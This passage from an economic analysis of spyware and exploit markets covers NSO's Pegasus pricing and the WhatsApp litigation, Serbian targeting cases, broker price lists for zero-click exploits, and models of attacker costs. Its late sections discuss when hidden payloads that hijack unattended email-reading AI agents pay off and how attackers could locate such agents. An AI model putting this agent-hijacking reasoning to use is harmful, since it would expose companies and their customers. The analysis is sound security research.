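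At the European price, each of the 15 device slots cost about $470,000. The price per victim was probably lower, because the limit of 15 applied to devices "at a time", which suggests a customer could finish with one phone and move on to another. Even so, few buyers could afford these prices. The CIA paid for Djibouti's purchase of NSO spyware, while the FBI bought the product to test it.

The licence fees also explain why NSO could afford to lose an exploit. One method served many customers, and in 2019 the WhatsApp licences alone brought in revenue of the same order as NSO's annual spending on all installation methods. A customer who had paid for a year of access would expect a replacement if WhatsApp blocked the method before the year ended.

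### What the lawsuit cost NSO

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, more than 376 times the compensation. In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, nine times the compensation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025) explains that a higher ratio would have required a finding of "particularly egregious" conduct. Hamilton thought that courts had not yet decided enough cases about unlawful smartphone surveillance to support that finding.

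NSO's total liability fell to about $4.4 million, less than the top price of a one-year licence for a single customer. The jury's original award was more than five times the 2019 revenue from the WhatsApp licences and might well have changed the economics of the business. The reduced award was probably too small to do that, although NSO also had to pay for six years of litigation.

The permanent injunction that Hamilton granted in the same order was a greater threat to NSO. It barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, taking its code apart or opening new accounts, and required NSO to delete the code it had built around the app. NSO had told the court that the kind of injunction WhatsApp wanted could put it out of business. Smalley (2025), in *USA*, reported that NSO appealed in November and called the outcome "catastrophic".

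However, the injunction has large gaps. Hamilton limited it to WhatsApp because the evidence did not involve any other Meta service, and she excluded NSO's government customers because they were not parties to the case. It also does not cover Apple's iMessage.

### Links remained in use

Attackers continued to use links after zero-click attacks became available. On 14 February 2025, two journalists at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network in Serbia received messages on Viber, a messaging app, from the same unknown Serbian number. One of them, whom Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) calls "Bogdana", had met sources close to the government the day before. Her message asked whether she had information that "he is next" and included a link that looked like a news article. She was tempted to open it but did not. Her colleague Jelena Veljković deleted the message she received without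 clicking the link.

As in 2016, the targets' refusal to click led to an investigation. Both journalists contacted Amnesty's Security Lab, which tied the web address in Bogdana's message to Pegasus with high confidence. Veljković's message was gone, but a screenshot showed a blurred link of the same length and format as Bogdana's. Amnesty wrote to Viber about the attack within ten days.

But when the investigators opened Bogdana's link in a secure environment, it sent them to a real Serbian news site instead of an exploit. NSO's system does this when a link has expired or already been used, or when the phone isn't vulnerable. The operator still lost something, though less than Mansoor's attackers had. A link sent to a Serbian protest leader in July 2023 had led to the same news site, and Amnesty concluded that a single Serbian customer was probably responsible for both attacks.

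That customer probably had zero-click methods too. In 2023 investigators found zero-click attempts against two members of Serbian civil society, and Amnesty International later attributed those attempts to Pegasus. Amnesty does not explain why an operator with access to both methods would send a link. The operator may have had no working zero-click exploit for the targets' phones, one of which ran Android. It may also have preferred to risk a cheaper exploit on people likely to look for spyware.

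NSO itself may have returned to links on WhatsApp, though this is unproven. WhatsApp's *Fighting Spyware* (2026) accused it of trying to trick users into opening malicious links, in defiance of the injunction. Jungco (2026), in *Meta*, reported fewer than ten targets, mostly in Jordan and Lebanon, and no sign that any attempt had succeeded. WhatsApp asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, but she refused in October 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reported that WhatsApp had relied on the testimony of one Meta investigator and had chosen to limit the detail in its evidence, which the judge called "a calculated risk".

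### An exploit that outlived its fix

Removing the click helps an attacker because the target has no message to be suspicious of, as the next Serbian case shows. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) found that a zero-click attack through iMessage had infected the iPhone of a member of the student protest movement in December 2025 and January 2026. The student's first sign of trouble was a warning from Apple, which notifies users when it has strong evidence that spyware has targeted them.

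The student was one of twelve people who took such warnings to the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, in August 2026. That was about seven months after the infection, whereas Bogdana and Veljković had noticed something odd when their messages arrived or soon after. SHARE Foundation's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* counts at least 14 people targeted in this wave. Two of them had a different kind of spyware, which someone has to install by hand. One was a student whose phone the police had confiscated during questioning.

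Citizen Lab believes that Apple had patched the iMessage exploit as of iOS 18.4.1, which was released on 16 April 2025, at least seven months before the infection. If Citizen Lab is right, NSO's customer used an exploit that no longer worked on an up-to-date iPhone, and the student's phone must have been running an older version of iOS. Citizen Lab does not say which version. The fix may also have come before iOS 18.4.1, since "as of" leaves open whether an earlier version already contained it.

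A patch protects a phone only once the owner installs it, so spyware customers can keep using the exploit against anyone who has put off updating. Patches work well for people who update promptly. The two Serbian zero-click attempts in 2023 failed because both iPhones had the latest software, according to an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The WhatsApp methods were more fragile because each attack had to pass through WhatsApp's servers, where the company could block a method without waiting for users to update. WhatsApp could also see traces of an attack that the victim could not. By removing the click, NSO took away the target's chance to refuse the attack and made the target much less likely to report it, but WhatsApp and Apple could still notice it.

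### Rebuilding after a loss

NSO repeatedly lost zero-click methods and replaced them. It moved from Heaven to Eden to Erised on WhatsApp in about two years, and from KISMET to FORCEDENTRY to BLASTPASS on iMessage between 2020 and 2023. The exploit used on the Serbian student is probably newer than these.

NSO continued this work despite the lawsuit and the publicity. In August 2024 its chief executive, Yaron Shohat, testified that the company still had ways of installing Pegasus. A month later a lawyer asked Gazneli whether NSO still worked to get around WhatsApp's security measures, and he answered "this is our business". NSO said that it no longer used WhatsApp's servers to install Pegasus, but it did not deny that Pegasus still collected WhatsApp messages from infected phones.

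NSO could build on its earlier work each time it needed a new way in. It kept its modified app and everything it had learned from WhatsApp's code, so WhatsApp's lawyers compared it to a safecracker who still has his tools. The US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that NSO still had the expertise and commercial incentive to get back in. A replacement may therefore have cost much less than the first method, but there are no published figures for the cost of any single method.

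This is strong evidence about NSO but weaker evidence about spyware vendors in general. NSO had investors, experienced researchers and customers who paid around $7 million each, and its most valuable product would have been much less appealing without a zero-click method. A vendor that lost its only exploit and gave up would have attracted far less attention from investigators and courts. It is also unclear how many of the flaws NSO's staff found and how many it bought from outside researchers, whose work brokers were also bidding for.

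## How much more do brokers offer for zero-click than for one-click exploits?

Exploit brokers have offered between 1.33 and 3 times as much for a zero-click exploit as for a one-click exploit against the same target. These figures come from lists that a few brokers have published of what they will pay researchers. Brokers keep their actual purchases secret. Zerodium, founded in 2015, was the first to publish such a list, according to Help Net Security's *Zerodium offers $2 million for remote iOS jailbreak*.

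The zero-click premium is the zero-click price divided by the one-click price. A premium of 1 would mean that the two prices were equal. Both prices have to come from the same list and be for the same target. For example, the broker Crowdfense's highest zero-click iPhone offer in 2024 was seven times Zerodium's one-click offer in late 2019, but much of that gap reflects a different buyer and several years of rising prices.

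### Offers for both versions

In the price lists, remote code execution means that the attacker can run code inside the program that receives the message. Privilege escalation means then gaining more control over the device, and an exploit with persistence keeps the attacker's access after the phone restarts. A remote jailbreak of an iPhone is in effect a full chain.

Every price in the table is a maximum. Zerodium's 2017 prices come from Security Affairs' *Zerodium payouts for Messaging, Email App Exploits are $500,000*, and its January 2019 prices come from The Hacker News. Its September 2019 prices come from Vice's *Exploit Sellers Say There are More iPhone Hacks on the Market* and CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019). SecurityWeek's *Research Firm Offers $3 Million for iOS, Android 0-Days* reported the 2019 offers of Crowdfense, which is based in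 the United Arab Emirates. *Zero-day broker Operation Zero offers up to $4 million for Telegram exploits* (Paganini, 2025) reproduced a post by Operation Zero, a Russian broker.

| Broker and date | Category | Zero-click | One-click | Difference | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium, August 2017 | Remote iPhone jailbreak | $1.5 million | $1 million | $500,000 | 1.5 |
| Zerodium, January 2019 | Remote iOS jailbreak | $2 million | $1.5 million | $500,000 | 1.33 |
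| Crowdfense, 2019 | Remote code execution in a messaging or SMS app | $1.5 million | $1 million | $500,000 | 1.5 |
| Zerodium, September 2019 | iOS full chain | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | 2.0 |
| Zerodium, September 2019 | WhatsApp remote code execution with privilege escalation | $1.5 million | $1 million | $500,000 | 1.5 |
| Operation Zero, March 2025 | Telegram remote code execution | $1.5 million | $500,000 | $1 million | 3.0 |

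The WhatsApp row is less certain than the others because CERT-EU's memo labels the more expensive exploit as zero-click but does not specify whether the cheaper one needs a click. The lower price suggests that it does.

The zero-click offers vary little, from $1.5 million to $2 million. The one-click offers range from $500,000 to $1.5 million and account for most of the variation in the premium. In dollars, the brokers offered between $500,000 and $1 million more for a zero-click exploit.

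The Telegram premium is the highest partly because Operation Zero's zero-click and one-click prices covered a smaller part of the attack, since both exploits only had to run code inside Telegram. It offered up to $4 million for a full chain. The post did not specify whether this was for a zero-click chain, but if it was, the steps after the break-in to Telegram would account for $2.5 million of the price. Adding the same $2.5 million to the one-click price gives $3 million for a one-click full chain. The premium would then fall to 1.33, although removing the click would still add $1 million.

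Much of the work in a full chain is the same whether or not the victim clicks, so a premium calculated on full chains understates how much more a broker would pay for the zero-click entry alone.

### What Crowdfense's 2024 list leaves out

In April 2024 Crowdfense published much higher prices, but it labelled none of the entries one-click. Paganini (2024), in *Crowdfense is offering a larger 30M USD exploit acquisition program*, listed the categories. These are the main ones for phones and browsers:

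| Category | Offer | Labelled zero-click? |
|---|---|---|
| SMS/MMS full chain | $7 million to $9 million | Yes |
| iOS full chain | $5 million to $7 million | Yes |
| Android full chain | $5 million | Yes |
| iOS, remote code execution and sandbox escape | $3.5 million | No |
| Safari, remote code execution and privilege escalation | $2.5 million to $3.5 million | No |
| Chrome, remote code execution and privilege escalation | $2 million to $3 million | No |

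Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege* treats the Safari and Chrome entries as one-click full chains, reasonably, since a browser exploit normally requires the victim to open a web page. On that reading, the zero-click price for iPhone is 2.0 times the one-click price at both ends of the price ranges. For Android, it is 1.67 to 2.5 times, depending on the Chrome price used. The text-message chain, the most expensive item on the list, still has no one-click counterpart.

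Crowdfense's 2019 list allows the same rough comparison. It offered $3 million for a zero-click attack on either kind of phone, $2.5 million for an attack on an iPhone through Safari, and $2 million for one on Android through Chrome. The zero-click price was therefore 1.2 times the Safari price and 1.5 times the Chrome price. Crowdfense's zero-click premium for iPhones seems to have risen considerably over the next five years, while both iPhone prices went up. But the entries may differ in more than whether they require a click. For instance, the 2019 list required the zero-click iPhone exploit to have persistence, and it is unclear whether the Safari exploit had to as well.

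A zero-click exploit does not always earn more than a browser exploit. Trend Micro also lists Crowdfense's prices for desktop exploits, which include $1 million for a zero-click full chain against Windows and $1.5 million for a full chain against Chrome. These prices are for different targets, so they can't be used to calculate a zero-click premium, but they show that the target can affect the price more than whether the victim has to click.

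### What Apple pays for the same distinction

Apple pays researchers as a defender, rewarding them for reporting flaws so that it can fix them. In October 2025, it announced that its maximum bounty for a zero-click chain would rise from $1 million to $2 million, and its maximum for a one-click chain from $250,000 to $1 million. Its zero-click premium, the ratio of the two maximums, therefore fell from 4.0 to 2.0.

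The premium fell because Apple quadrupled its one-click reward but only doubled its zero-click reward. Apple said it was raising rewards for attacks that resemble real ones, and that spyware makers still rely heavily on one-click attacks through the browser. This fits the Serbian case, in which a Pegasus customer that probably had zero-click methods still sent links.

Apple's current table also sets rewards by how much control the attack gains. The $2 million is for a zero-click attack that takes control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. A zero-click attack that gains some control of the device but does not reach the kernel earns at most $350,000. Reaching the kernel therefore multiplies the zero-click reward by almost six, while removing the click from a kernel attack only doubles the reward. Apple also doubles the reward if the attack gets past protections specific to Lockdown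 Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk, and adds a smaller bonus for flaws that are new in test versions of its software. With both bonuses, the top reward reaches $5 million.

Brokers offer more than Apple, and Trend Micro attributes the difference to secrecy. Reporting a flaw to its maker helps get it fixed, whereas a broker's customers can keep using the flaws they buy. Trend Micro buys flaws itself and reports them to manufacturers. It has no fixed price list, but it considers, among other things, whether an attacker would have to trick someone into helping. Defenders therefore also pay more for zero-click attacks, even though they have no use for a secret way into a phone.

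### Ceilings and advertisements

A list price is the most that a broker will pay, and few exploits would qualify for it. The Hacker News reported that Zerodium's payment depended on whether an exploit was a full chain, how reliable it was, whether it worked on current versions and whether the attacked program kept running afterwards. Operation Zero wrote that its prices for Telegram exploits depended on each exploit's limitations and the access it gave.

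A high advertised price also attracts attention from researchers and the press, even if the broker never pays it. In September 2023 Operation Zero advertised between $200,000 and $20 million for phone exploits, according to Security Affairs' *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*. CPO Magazine quoted Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, who called the range "incredibly broad" and the upper figure "irrationally high". Operation Zero's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, said the offer might be temporary, according to Cyber Security News.

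Russian prices may also compensate sellers for risk. 9to5Mac, summarising a TechCrunch report, suggested that the war in Ukraine and subsequent sanctions could have inflated them, because many researchers cannot or will not sell to a Russian company.

Price lists can also be too low, because brokers seldom update them. Zelenyuk told SecurityWeek that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably offering more in 2023 than their public lists showed. This claim served his interests by making his own offer look less extravagant, but Crowdfense did more than double its top iPhone price in 2024.

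*A WhatsApp zero-day exploit can cost several million dollars* (Paganini, 2023) reports that, according to a leaked document, a company was selling a zero-click WhatsApp exploit for Android for about $1.7 million in 2021. The exploit worked on Android versions 9 to 11 and used a flaw in code that displays images. Zerodium's most recent known offer to buy a zero-click WhatsApp exploit was $1.5 million. This is close to the company's asking price, which suggests that Zerodium's listed prices were at least of the right order of magnitude, although the document does not show that anyone paid the $1.7 million.

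### What Operation Zero paid Peter Williams

A criminal case provides a rare record of what a broker paid. Peter Williams was an executive, and later general manager, at Trenchant, a part of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits for the US government and its allies. From 2022 to 2025 he stole exploits from Trenchant and sold them to the broker Operation Zero. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

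The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* states that Williams sold at least eight exploit components under contracts worth up to $4 million and received $1.3 million. For eight components, that is about $162,500 each, compared with up to $500,000 each under the contracts. SecurityWeek reported that the US State Department gives the same figure for the payment. But Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* notes that the court documents mention upfront payments "in excess of" $1.3 million, so the total may be higher.

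The contracts behind these averages varied widely in value. Journalist Kim Zetter's publication Zero Day gives three of the amounts. Williams signed the first contract in 2022 for about $240,000, another in December 2023 for $2 million, and one in June 2025 for $500,000. That leaves roughly $1.3 million for the other five, or about $250,000 each on average.

According to the court papers, the $2 million was "consistent with a public bug bounty" that the buyer had advertised in September 2023. *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools* recounts that prosecutors also read one of Operation Zero's posts aloud in court. If the advertised bounty was the offer of $200,000 to $20 million, almost any price would have been consistent with it. Still, the contract shows that Operation Zero was willing to promise a seven-figure sum for a single tool. It probably didn't pay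 the full amount, because $2 million is more than Williams is known to have received for all eight tools.

Operation Zero reduced its risk by paying in stages. It generally promised a first payment once it had confirmed that an exploit worked, and more if the exploit kept working. Under the June 2025 contract, Williams was to receive $300,000, followed by two payments of $100,000. In another case, he agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month. Exploits that stopped working may therefore explain part of the gap between $4 million and $1.3 million. His confession may explain some of it too, since it came before the last payment on the 2025 contract was due.

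The $162,500 is less than one per cent of the advertised $20 million, but the two figures don't show what share of their list prices brokers pay. The Department of Justice describes what Williams sold as components, whereas the $20 million was for a complete chain against a phone. Williams was also selling stolen goods under a false name, which must have weakened his bargaining position. Prosecutors have not disclosed which products the tools attacked or whether any of the tools worked without a click, so the case provides no evidence about the zero-click premium.

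The same tools may have been worth far more to Trenchant. Williams told the FBI that two of the eight were worth about $35 million, and the Department of Justice gives that sum as the company's loss. The court ordered him to pay $10 million in restitution on top of an earlier $1.3 million, according to a later article in Zero Day. Trenchant could sell a working exploit to several allied governments and keep supporting it, so the $35 million and $10 million figures measure its lost business, while the $1.3 million is what one buyer paid Williams.

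### How a glut lowered the one-click price

Zerodium's iOS premium rose from 1.33 to 2.0 in September 2019, when Zerodium cut its one-click offer from $1.5 million to $1 million and left its zero-click offer at $2 million. CERT-EU's memo reports that the price of the zero-click chain fell by $500,000, but that price was already $2 million in the January list. CERT-EU seems to have confused it with the one-click price.

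Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, told Vice that the market was "flooded by iOS exploits, mostly Safari and iMessage chains". He said so many researchers had begun working full time on iOS that Zerodium was refusing some of what they offered. As a buyer, Bekrar had an interest in telling sellers that their exploits were common. But Andrea Zapparoli Manzoni, the director of Crowdfense, agreed that more iOS chains were on the market, though he said not all of them were "intelligence-grade". Vice also cautioned that each broker sees only part of the market, because some deal with a short list of countries and China controls many of its own researchers.

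The surplus explains the one-click price better than the zero-click price. Bekrar included iMessage chains in the surplus, and iMessage was a well-known way to attack an iPhone without a click, so the zero-click offer might have been expected to fall too. The published prices don't show why it didn't. Most of the iMessage chains may still have needed a click or been too unreliable to sell, or customers may have wanted zero-click exploits enough to absorb the extra supply.

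At the same time, Zerodium offered $2.5 million for a zero-click chain against Android, more than it offered for one against the iPhone. Bekrar said that Android's security was improving with each version and that zero-click attacks on it were especially hard to develop. Zapparoli Manzoni pointed to the variety of Android phones, which makes it nearly impossible to build one chain that works on all of them. An iOS chain will probably work on every iPhone running the same version of iOS.

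### Scarcity, demand and reliability

An exploit can be expensive because few people can make it, because buyers want it badly, or because it works dependably. These causes often occur together, and brokers' explanations combine them. In 2017, according to Wccftech, Bekrar attributed Zerodium's prices for messaging-app exploits both to high demand and to the apps' small attack surface, which made usable flaws hard to find. The demand came from governments that wanted to read private messages.

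The 2019 price cut is the best evidence that prices reflect scarcity. Two competing brokers reported a larger supply of exploits, and government demand for iPhone exploits is unlikely to have fallen by a third within eight months. Zelenyuk told TechCrunch in 2023 that prices depend heavily on what is available on the market.

Demand is easier to see in the choice of targets. Zapparoli Manzoni said that some important people were moving from Apple to Android, which made a good Android chain "immediately more valuable". The exploit would be no harder to build, but a buyer could use it against more interesting people. Help Net Security noted that, across its price list, Zerodium offered more for exploits against personal devices than for those against servers, which fitted the company's claim to sell mainly to police and other government agencies.

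Reliability affects how close an exploit's price gets to the maximum. A spyware vendor needs an exploit that works on most of the phones its customers target and doesn't alert the owner by causing a crash. This is probably what Zapparoli Manzoni meant by "intelligence-grade", and it explains how the best iPhone exploits can remain expensive even when the market is full of them. Operation Zero's staged payments also rewarded durability, because Williams would earn the later instalments only if the exploit still worked.

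Comparing zero-click and one-click prices for the same target on the same broker's list removes some of these influences. The information on the phone is worth the same to a buyer with either exploit, so demand for it cannot explain the gap. But the premium still combines the extra difficulty of breaking in without a click with the extra value of an attack that the target cannot refuse or report. No broker has published a breakdown. Even with one, the two would be hard to separate, because a buyer's wish for secrecy sets the most it will pay, and the number of researchers who can do the work determines how close the price comes to that limit.

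### The lists in 2026 and the effect of AI

Of the three brokers in the tables above, only Crowdfense is known to have a current public price list and is not under US sanctions. Zerodium appears to have closed in early 2025. SecurityWeek's *Russian Firm Offers $4 Million for Telegram Exploits* reported that Zerodium's social media posts had disappeared and that its website showed only an encryption key for contacting it. Crowdfense's list still showed its 2024 prices when Trend Micro consulted it in April 2026.

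The United States sanctioned Operation Zero and Zelenyuk in February 2026, the day Williams was sentenced. The Treasury accused the company of selling the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to *Treasury sanctions Russian zero day broker accused of buying exploits* (2026).

The newest broker's price list dates from August 2025, when Advanced Security Solutions opened in the United Arab Emirates. *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools* reported that the company would pay up to $20 million for a way to break into any smartphone with a text message, and $15 million for the same kind of attack on only Android phones or only iPhones. It offered $5 million for Chrome exploits and $1 million for Safari exploits. The difference between the $15 million and $1 million offers can't be used as the premium for zero-click, because a Safari exploit may cover only the first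 part of an attack. The $20 million offer is also not necessarily for a zero-click exploit, because the text message could contain a link that the target has to tap. The US sanctions of February 2026 included a broker that Zero Day calls Advance Security Solutions, apparently the same company.

AI has made some exploits much cheaper to produce. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model produced 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, while the previous best model produced two under the same conditions. In July 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber used an OpenAI model to find a way to take over websites that run WordPress, a popular publishing program. Pixee (2026), a security vendor, puts the computing cost at about $25 and notes that brokers offer up to $500,000 for such an exploit.

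Pixee concludes that the price of attacking has collapsed. But the $25 is the cost of finding the flaw, not a price a broker paid. It also excludes any unsuccessful searches and the work of setting up the model. There is no published evidence so far that AI-assisted discovery has changed what brokers offer for exploits of phones or anything else, though they may have changed their private offers without updating their lists.

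Even if AI increases the supply of exploits, the zero-click premium may not shrink. If models became good at browser exploits before they could build zero-click phone chains, the one-click price would fall first and the premium would rise, as it did in 2019. The price of a WordPress exploit may show AI's effect sooner. Crowdfense was offering $500,000 for one when Trend Micro checked in April 2026, three months before Searchlight Cyber's discovery, and no later list shows whether that price has held.

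## When is removing the click worth an attacker's money?

Removing the click is worth money to an attacker only when the target would not have clicked. An attacker whose targets open most links gains little from it, but one targeting someone like Ahmed Mansoor, who sent the links he received to Citizen Lab instead of opening them, may fail without it. A small model shows how much this difference should be worth, and a similar one compares phishing emails with payloads for AI agents.

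### What the missing clicks are worth

Let c be the chance that the target clicks, q the chance that the exploit works once it has started, and V the value to the attacker of getting into the phone. A one-click attack succeeds only if the target clicks and the exploit works, so it is worth c × q × V on average. A zero-click attack doesn't require the click, so its average worth is q × V, which is 1/c times as much.

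In an invented example, access to a phone is worth $1 million, one-click and zero-click exploits both work 80% of the time once triggered, and the target clicks one link in four. The one-click attack is then worth $200,000 and the zero-click attack $800,000, so an attacker who plans a single attempt should pay at most $600,000 extra to remove the click. A more valuable target would raise that limit, but the zero-click attack would still be worth four times as much as the one-click attack, because the ratio depends only on the click rate.

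If buyers' demand alone set prices, the zero-click premiums on brokers' lists would reveal the click rates that buyers expect:

| Zero-click premium | Implied click rate |
|---|---|
| 1.33 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 33% |

These rates seem high for one message from a stranger, but an attacker can send several. If a target has a 10% chance of clicking each message, the chance of at least one click in seven messages is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. A premium of 2 could therefore fit a click rate of only 10% per message. This calculation assumes that ignoring one message doesn't change the chance of clicking the next, but someone who recognises the first as bait is probably less likely to click later ones.

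### Why the premium is a poor guide to click rates

When applied to past price changes, the model implies shifts in the click rate that are not believable. The rise in Zerodium's iOS premium in 2019 would mean that the click rate had dropped from 75% to 50% in eight months, and the fall in Apple's premium in 2025 would mean that people had suddenly become twice as likely to click.

The model gives only the maximum price a buyer would pay. If competition among sellers pushes only the one-click price below that maximum, the premium rises above 1/c even though people click as often as before.

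Some evidence suggests that exploits can sell for more than they cost to develop. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from a group of exploit developers. They estimated that labour for a typical exploit cost about $30,000, based on a month to find a flaw, 22 days to build the exploit and a salary of $150,000 plus overheads. Most exploits for government buyers sold for $50,000 to $100,000, and some for up to $300,000. They attribute most of the price to the exploits' value and short supply. The labour estimate leaves out equipment and failed searches, so the true cost was higher, and an exploit as elaborate as FORCEDENTRY must have cost far more.

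The risk of discovery also affects the premium, because attackers reuse exploits. Suppose each one-click attempt has a 2% chance of exposing the exploit and each zero-click attempt has a 1% chance. The one-click exploit will then last for 50 attempts on average, and the zero-click exploit for 100. With a click rate of 50%, the zero-click exploit is worth four times as much over its lifetime, compared with twice as much in the simple model. Repeated messages add to the risk too, since seven messages at 2% each have a 13% chance of exposing the exploit.

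Given the risk of discovery, the premiums of 1.33 to 3 look surprisingly low, at least for cautious targets. The most likely reason is that prices partly follow costs, and zero-click and one-click full chains have many of the same costs.

### How long an exploit lasts

An attacker also has to spread an exploit's price over its useful life. In the RAND data, flaws stayed unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years after the developers found them, although a quarter lasted less than a year and a half. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's stock in a given year. Exploits the group bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average. At $2 million, an exploit costs about $290,000 a year if it lasts 6.9 years and about $1.4 million a year if it lasts 1.4 years.

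These lifetimes may overstate how long spyware exploits last. The data end in March 2016, and lifetimes are counted from when a researcher finds a flaw, which may be long before anyone uses it. FORCEDENTRY lasted about seven months from its first suspected use to Apple's fix.

The study is also a weak test of whether exploits that need a user's help become public sooner. Client-side exploits, which usually require someone to open a page or file, were only 1.02 times as likely to become public at any given time as remote exploits, which usually do not. But the sample included just 12 client-side exploits, far too few to rule out a real difference. Exploits can also become public without anyone reporting a suspicious link, because outsiders can find the flaw by reading code.

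### Attacks on one person and attacks on everyone

A spyware customer pays to reach a chosen person's phone, while most criminals will accept any victim who brings in money. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research built an economic theory on this difference. His *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) calls an attack scalable if its cost hardly depends on how many people it is aimed at. Phishing is the usual example. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, reporting on Herley's work, noted that once the attacker has the equipment, ten million phishing emails cost barely more to send than five million.

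A targeted attack requires effort for every victim, so it reaches far fewer people than a mass attack. To compete, the attacker has to find victims who are worth much more than average. That works only if a few people hold most of the value and outsiders can see who they are. Herley argues that most people who neglect security come to no harm because attacking them individually would cost more than it earned.

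Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* states that a criminal can continue only if the average gain per attack exceeds the average cost. The average has to include failed attacks, and the cost has to include finding victims and turning access into money. An attack can therefore work well in one case and still lose money overall. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing bank passwords from the names of people's dogs. Such guesses may open an occasional account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the accounts were worth.

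Zero-click phone attacks could in principle scale, since sending one more message costs almost nothing. But Herley points out that attacks on millions of people are hard to hide and prompt defenders to respond. WhatsApp stopped NSO's Eden method after it had been used on about 1,400 phones. An attacker who sent a $2 million exploit to everyone would probably lose it within days, so the exploit is worth its price only to an attacker who uses it sparingly.

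### A payload against a phishing link

With unattended agents, an attacker who sends email to many addresses has a new option. A phishing email works if the recipient clicks and the click leads to a compromise, for example because the recipient types a password into a false page. An email with a payload works if an unattended agent that an attacker could hijack reads it, and if this particular payload succeeds against that agent. Assume that the two emails cost the same to send and that a compromise is worth the same either way. The payload is then the better choice when:

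(share of recipients with a hijackable unattended agent) × (payload success rate) > (click rate) × (chance that a click leads to a compromise)

Suppose 3% of recipients click a phishing link and half of those clicks lead to a compromise. Phishing then succeeds against 1.5% of recipients. A payload that works on 10% of hijackable agents does better only if more than 15% of recipients have such an agent.

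Whether removing the click is worth an attacker's money depends heavily on how often the payload succeeds and how valuable a hijacked agent is. The table shows what share of recipients would have to have a hijackable agent for the payload to match phishing. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Payload success rate | Agent worth a fifth of a phishing victim | Equal value | Agent worth five times as much |
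|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Impossible | Impossible | 30% |
| 5% | Impossible | 30% | 6% |
| 10% | 75% | 15% | 3% |
| 50% | 15% | 3% | 0.6% |

"Impossible" means that phishing would be the better choice even if every recipient had an agent. A fivefold increase in an agent's value has the same effect as a fivefold increase in the success rate, so an attacker could invest in either. An agent that can read a company's customer records might well be worth more than one employee's password, while one that only sorts newsletters is worth very little. The threshold also depends on the phishing click rate. If better training cut that rate from 3% to 1%, the 15% in the example would fall to 5%.

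The comparison is too strict in one respect, because an attacker can put a link for a person and a hidden payload for an agent in the same email. The payload then only has to earn more than it costs to add, including any income lost because spam filters block more of the emails. Payloads could therefore become common in ordinary phishing long before they would be worth sending alone.

Even so, the gain may be too small to cover the cost of developing a new payload. Suppose 20% of recipients have a hijackable agent and the payload works on 10% of those agents. It then succeeds against 2% of recipients, compared with 1.5% for phishing, which is 5,000 more victims per million emails. Herley reports that criminals paid $100 to $180 per thousand hacked computers in developed countries. At those prices, which date from about 2011, the extra victims would bring in $500 to $900. That would not cover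 the $30,000 of labour in a typical exploit in RAND's study, or even a week of a skilled person's time. To profit, an attacker needs agents worth far more than an ordinary computer, a payload that costs almost nothing, or a very large number of emails.

Access to a valuable system may also be hard to turn into money. Herley notes that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that cannot be reversed. A thief may have many more stolen passwords than mules. Someone who hijacks a support agent and steals customer records still has to find a buyer for them.

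### Finding the right agents

An attacker who writes a payload for one company's agent gives up scale and has to know where such agents are. Herley shows how hard this is when good targets are rare. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit, the attacker needs a visible clue that is about 500 times more common among good targets than among the rest. Mammograms, after decades of work with millions of known cases, reach a ratio of only about 14 in the figures he cites, flagging about 94% of women with cancer and 6.5% of women without it.

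Some unattended agents may be much easier to identify than Herley's typical victim. An attacker could email a harmless question to many support addresses at three in the morning and see which ones reply within seconds. Companies also tend to advertise their AI products. But emailing a question would not reveal an agent that silently files invoices or updates a database. Herley suggests that defenders create decoys to waste attackers' effort, and a company could do the same with fake agents that reply to email but have nothing worth stealing.

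### Why attackers put off new work

Criminals who already have a profitable method may not want a better one. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that a new exploit has a large upfront cost, while an old one costs almost nothing to keep using. A mass attacker should therefore switch only when so many people have installed the patch that the old exploit no longer pays.

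In their model, the attacker puts off building a new exploit as long as C/(rN) > δ/(λ + δ) × Δθ. C is the cost of the new exploit, r the revenue per machine, N the number of machines and Δθ the extra share of them that the new exploit would open up. λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ measures how much less the attacker values later income. If the new exploit works on the same machines as the old one, Δθ is close to zero and the attacker has little reason to build it.

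Allodi and colleagues tested this on attacks that Symantec's security software had recorded on more than a million computers, using data collected in 2013. When two attacks came 1,000 days apart, the second used the same exploit as the first about 20% of the time. It took around 800 days before a computer was more likely to face an attack on a new flaw than a repeat of the old one. Attackers also rarely used two exploits for the same version of a program. The main exception was a pair of exploits for Internet Explorer 7, the second of which was little more than a rearranged copy of the first.

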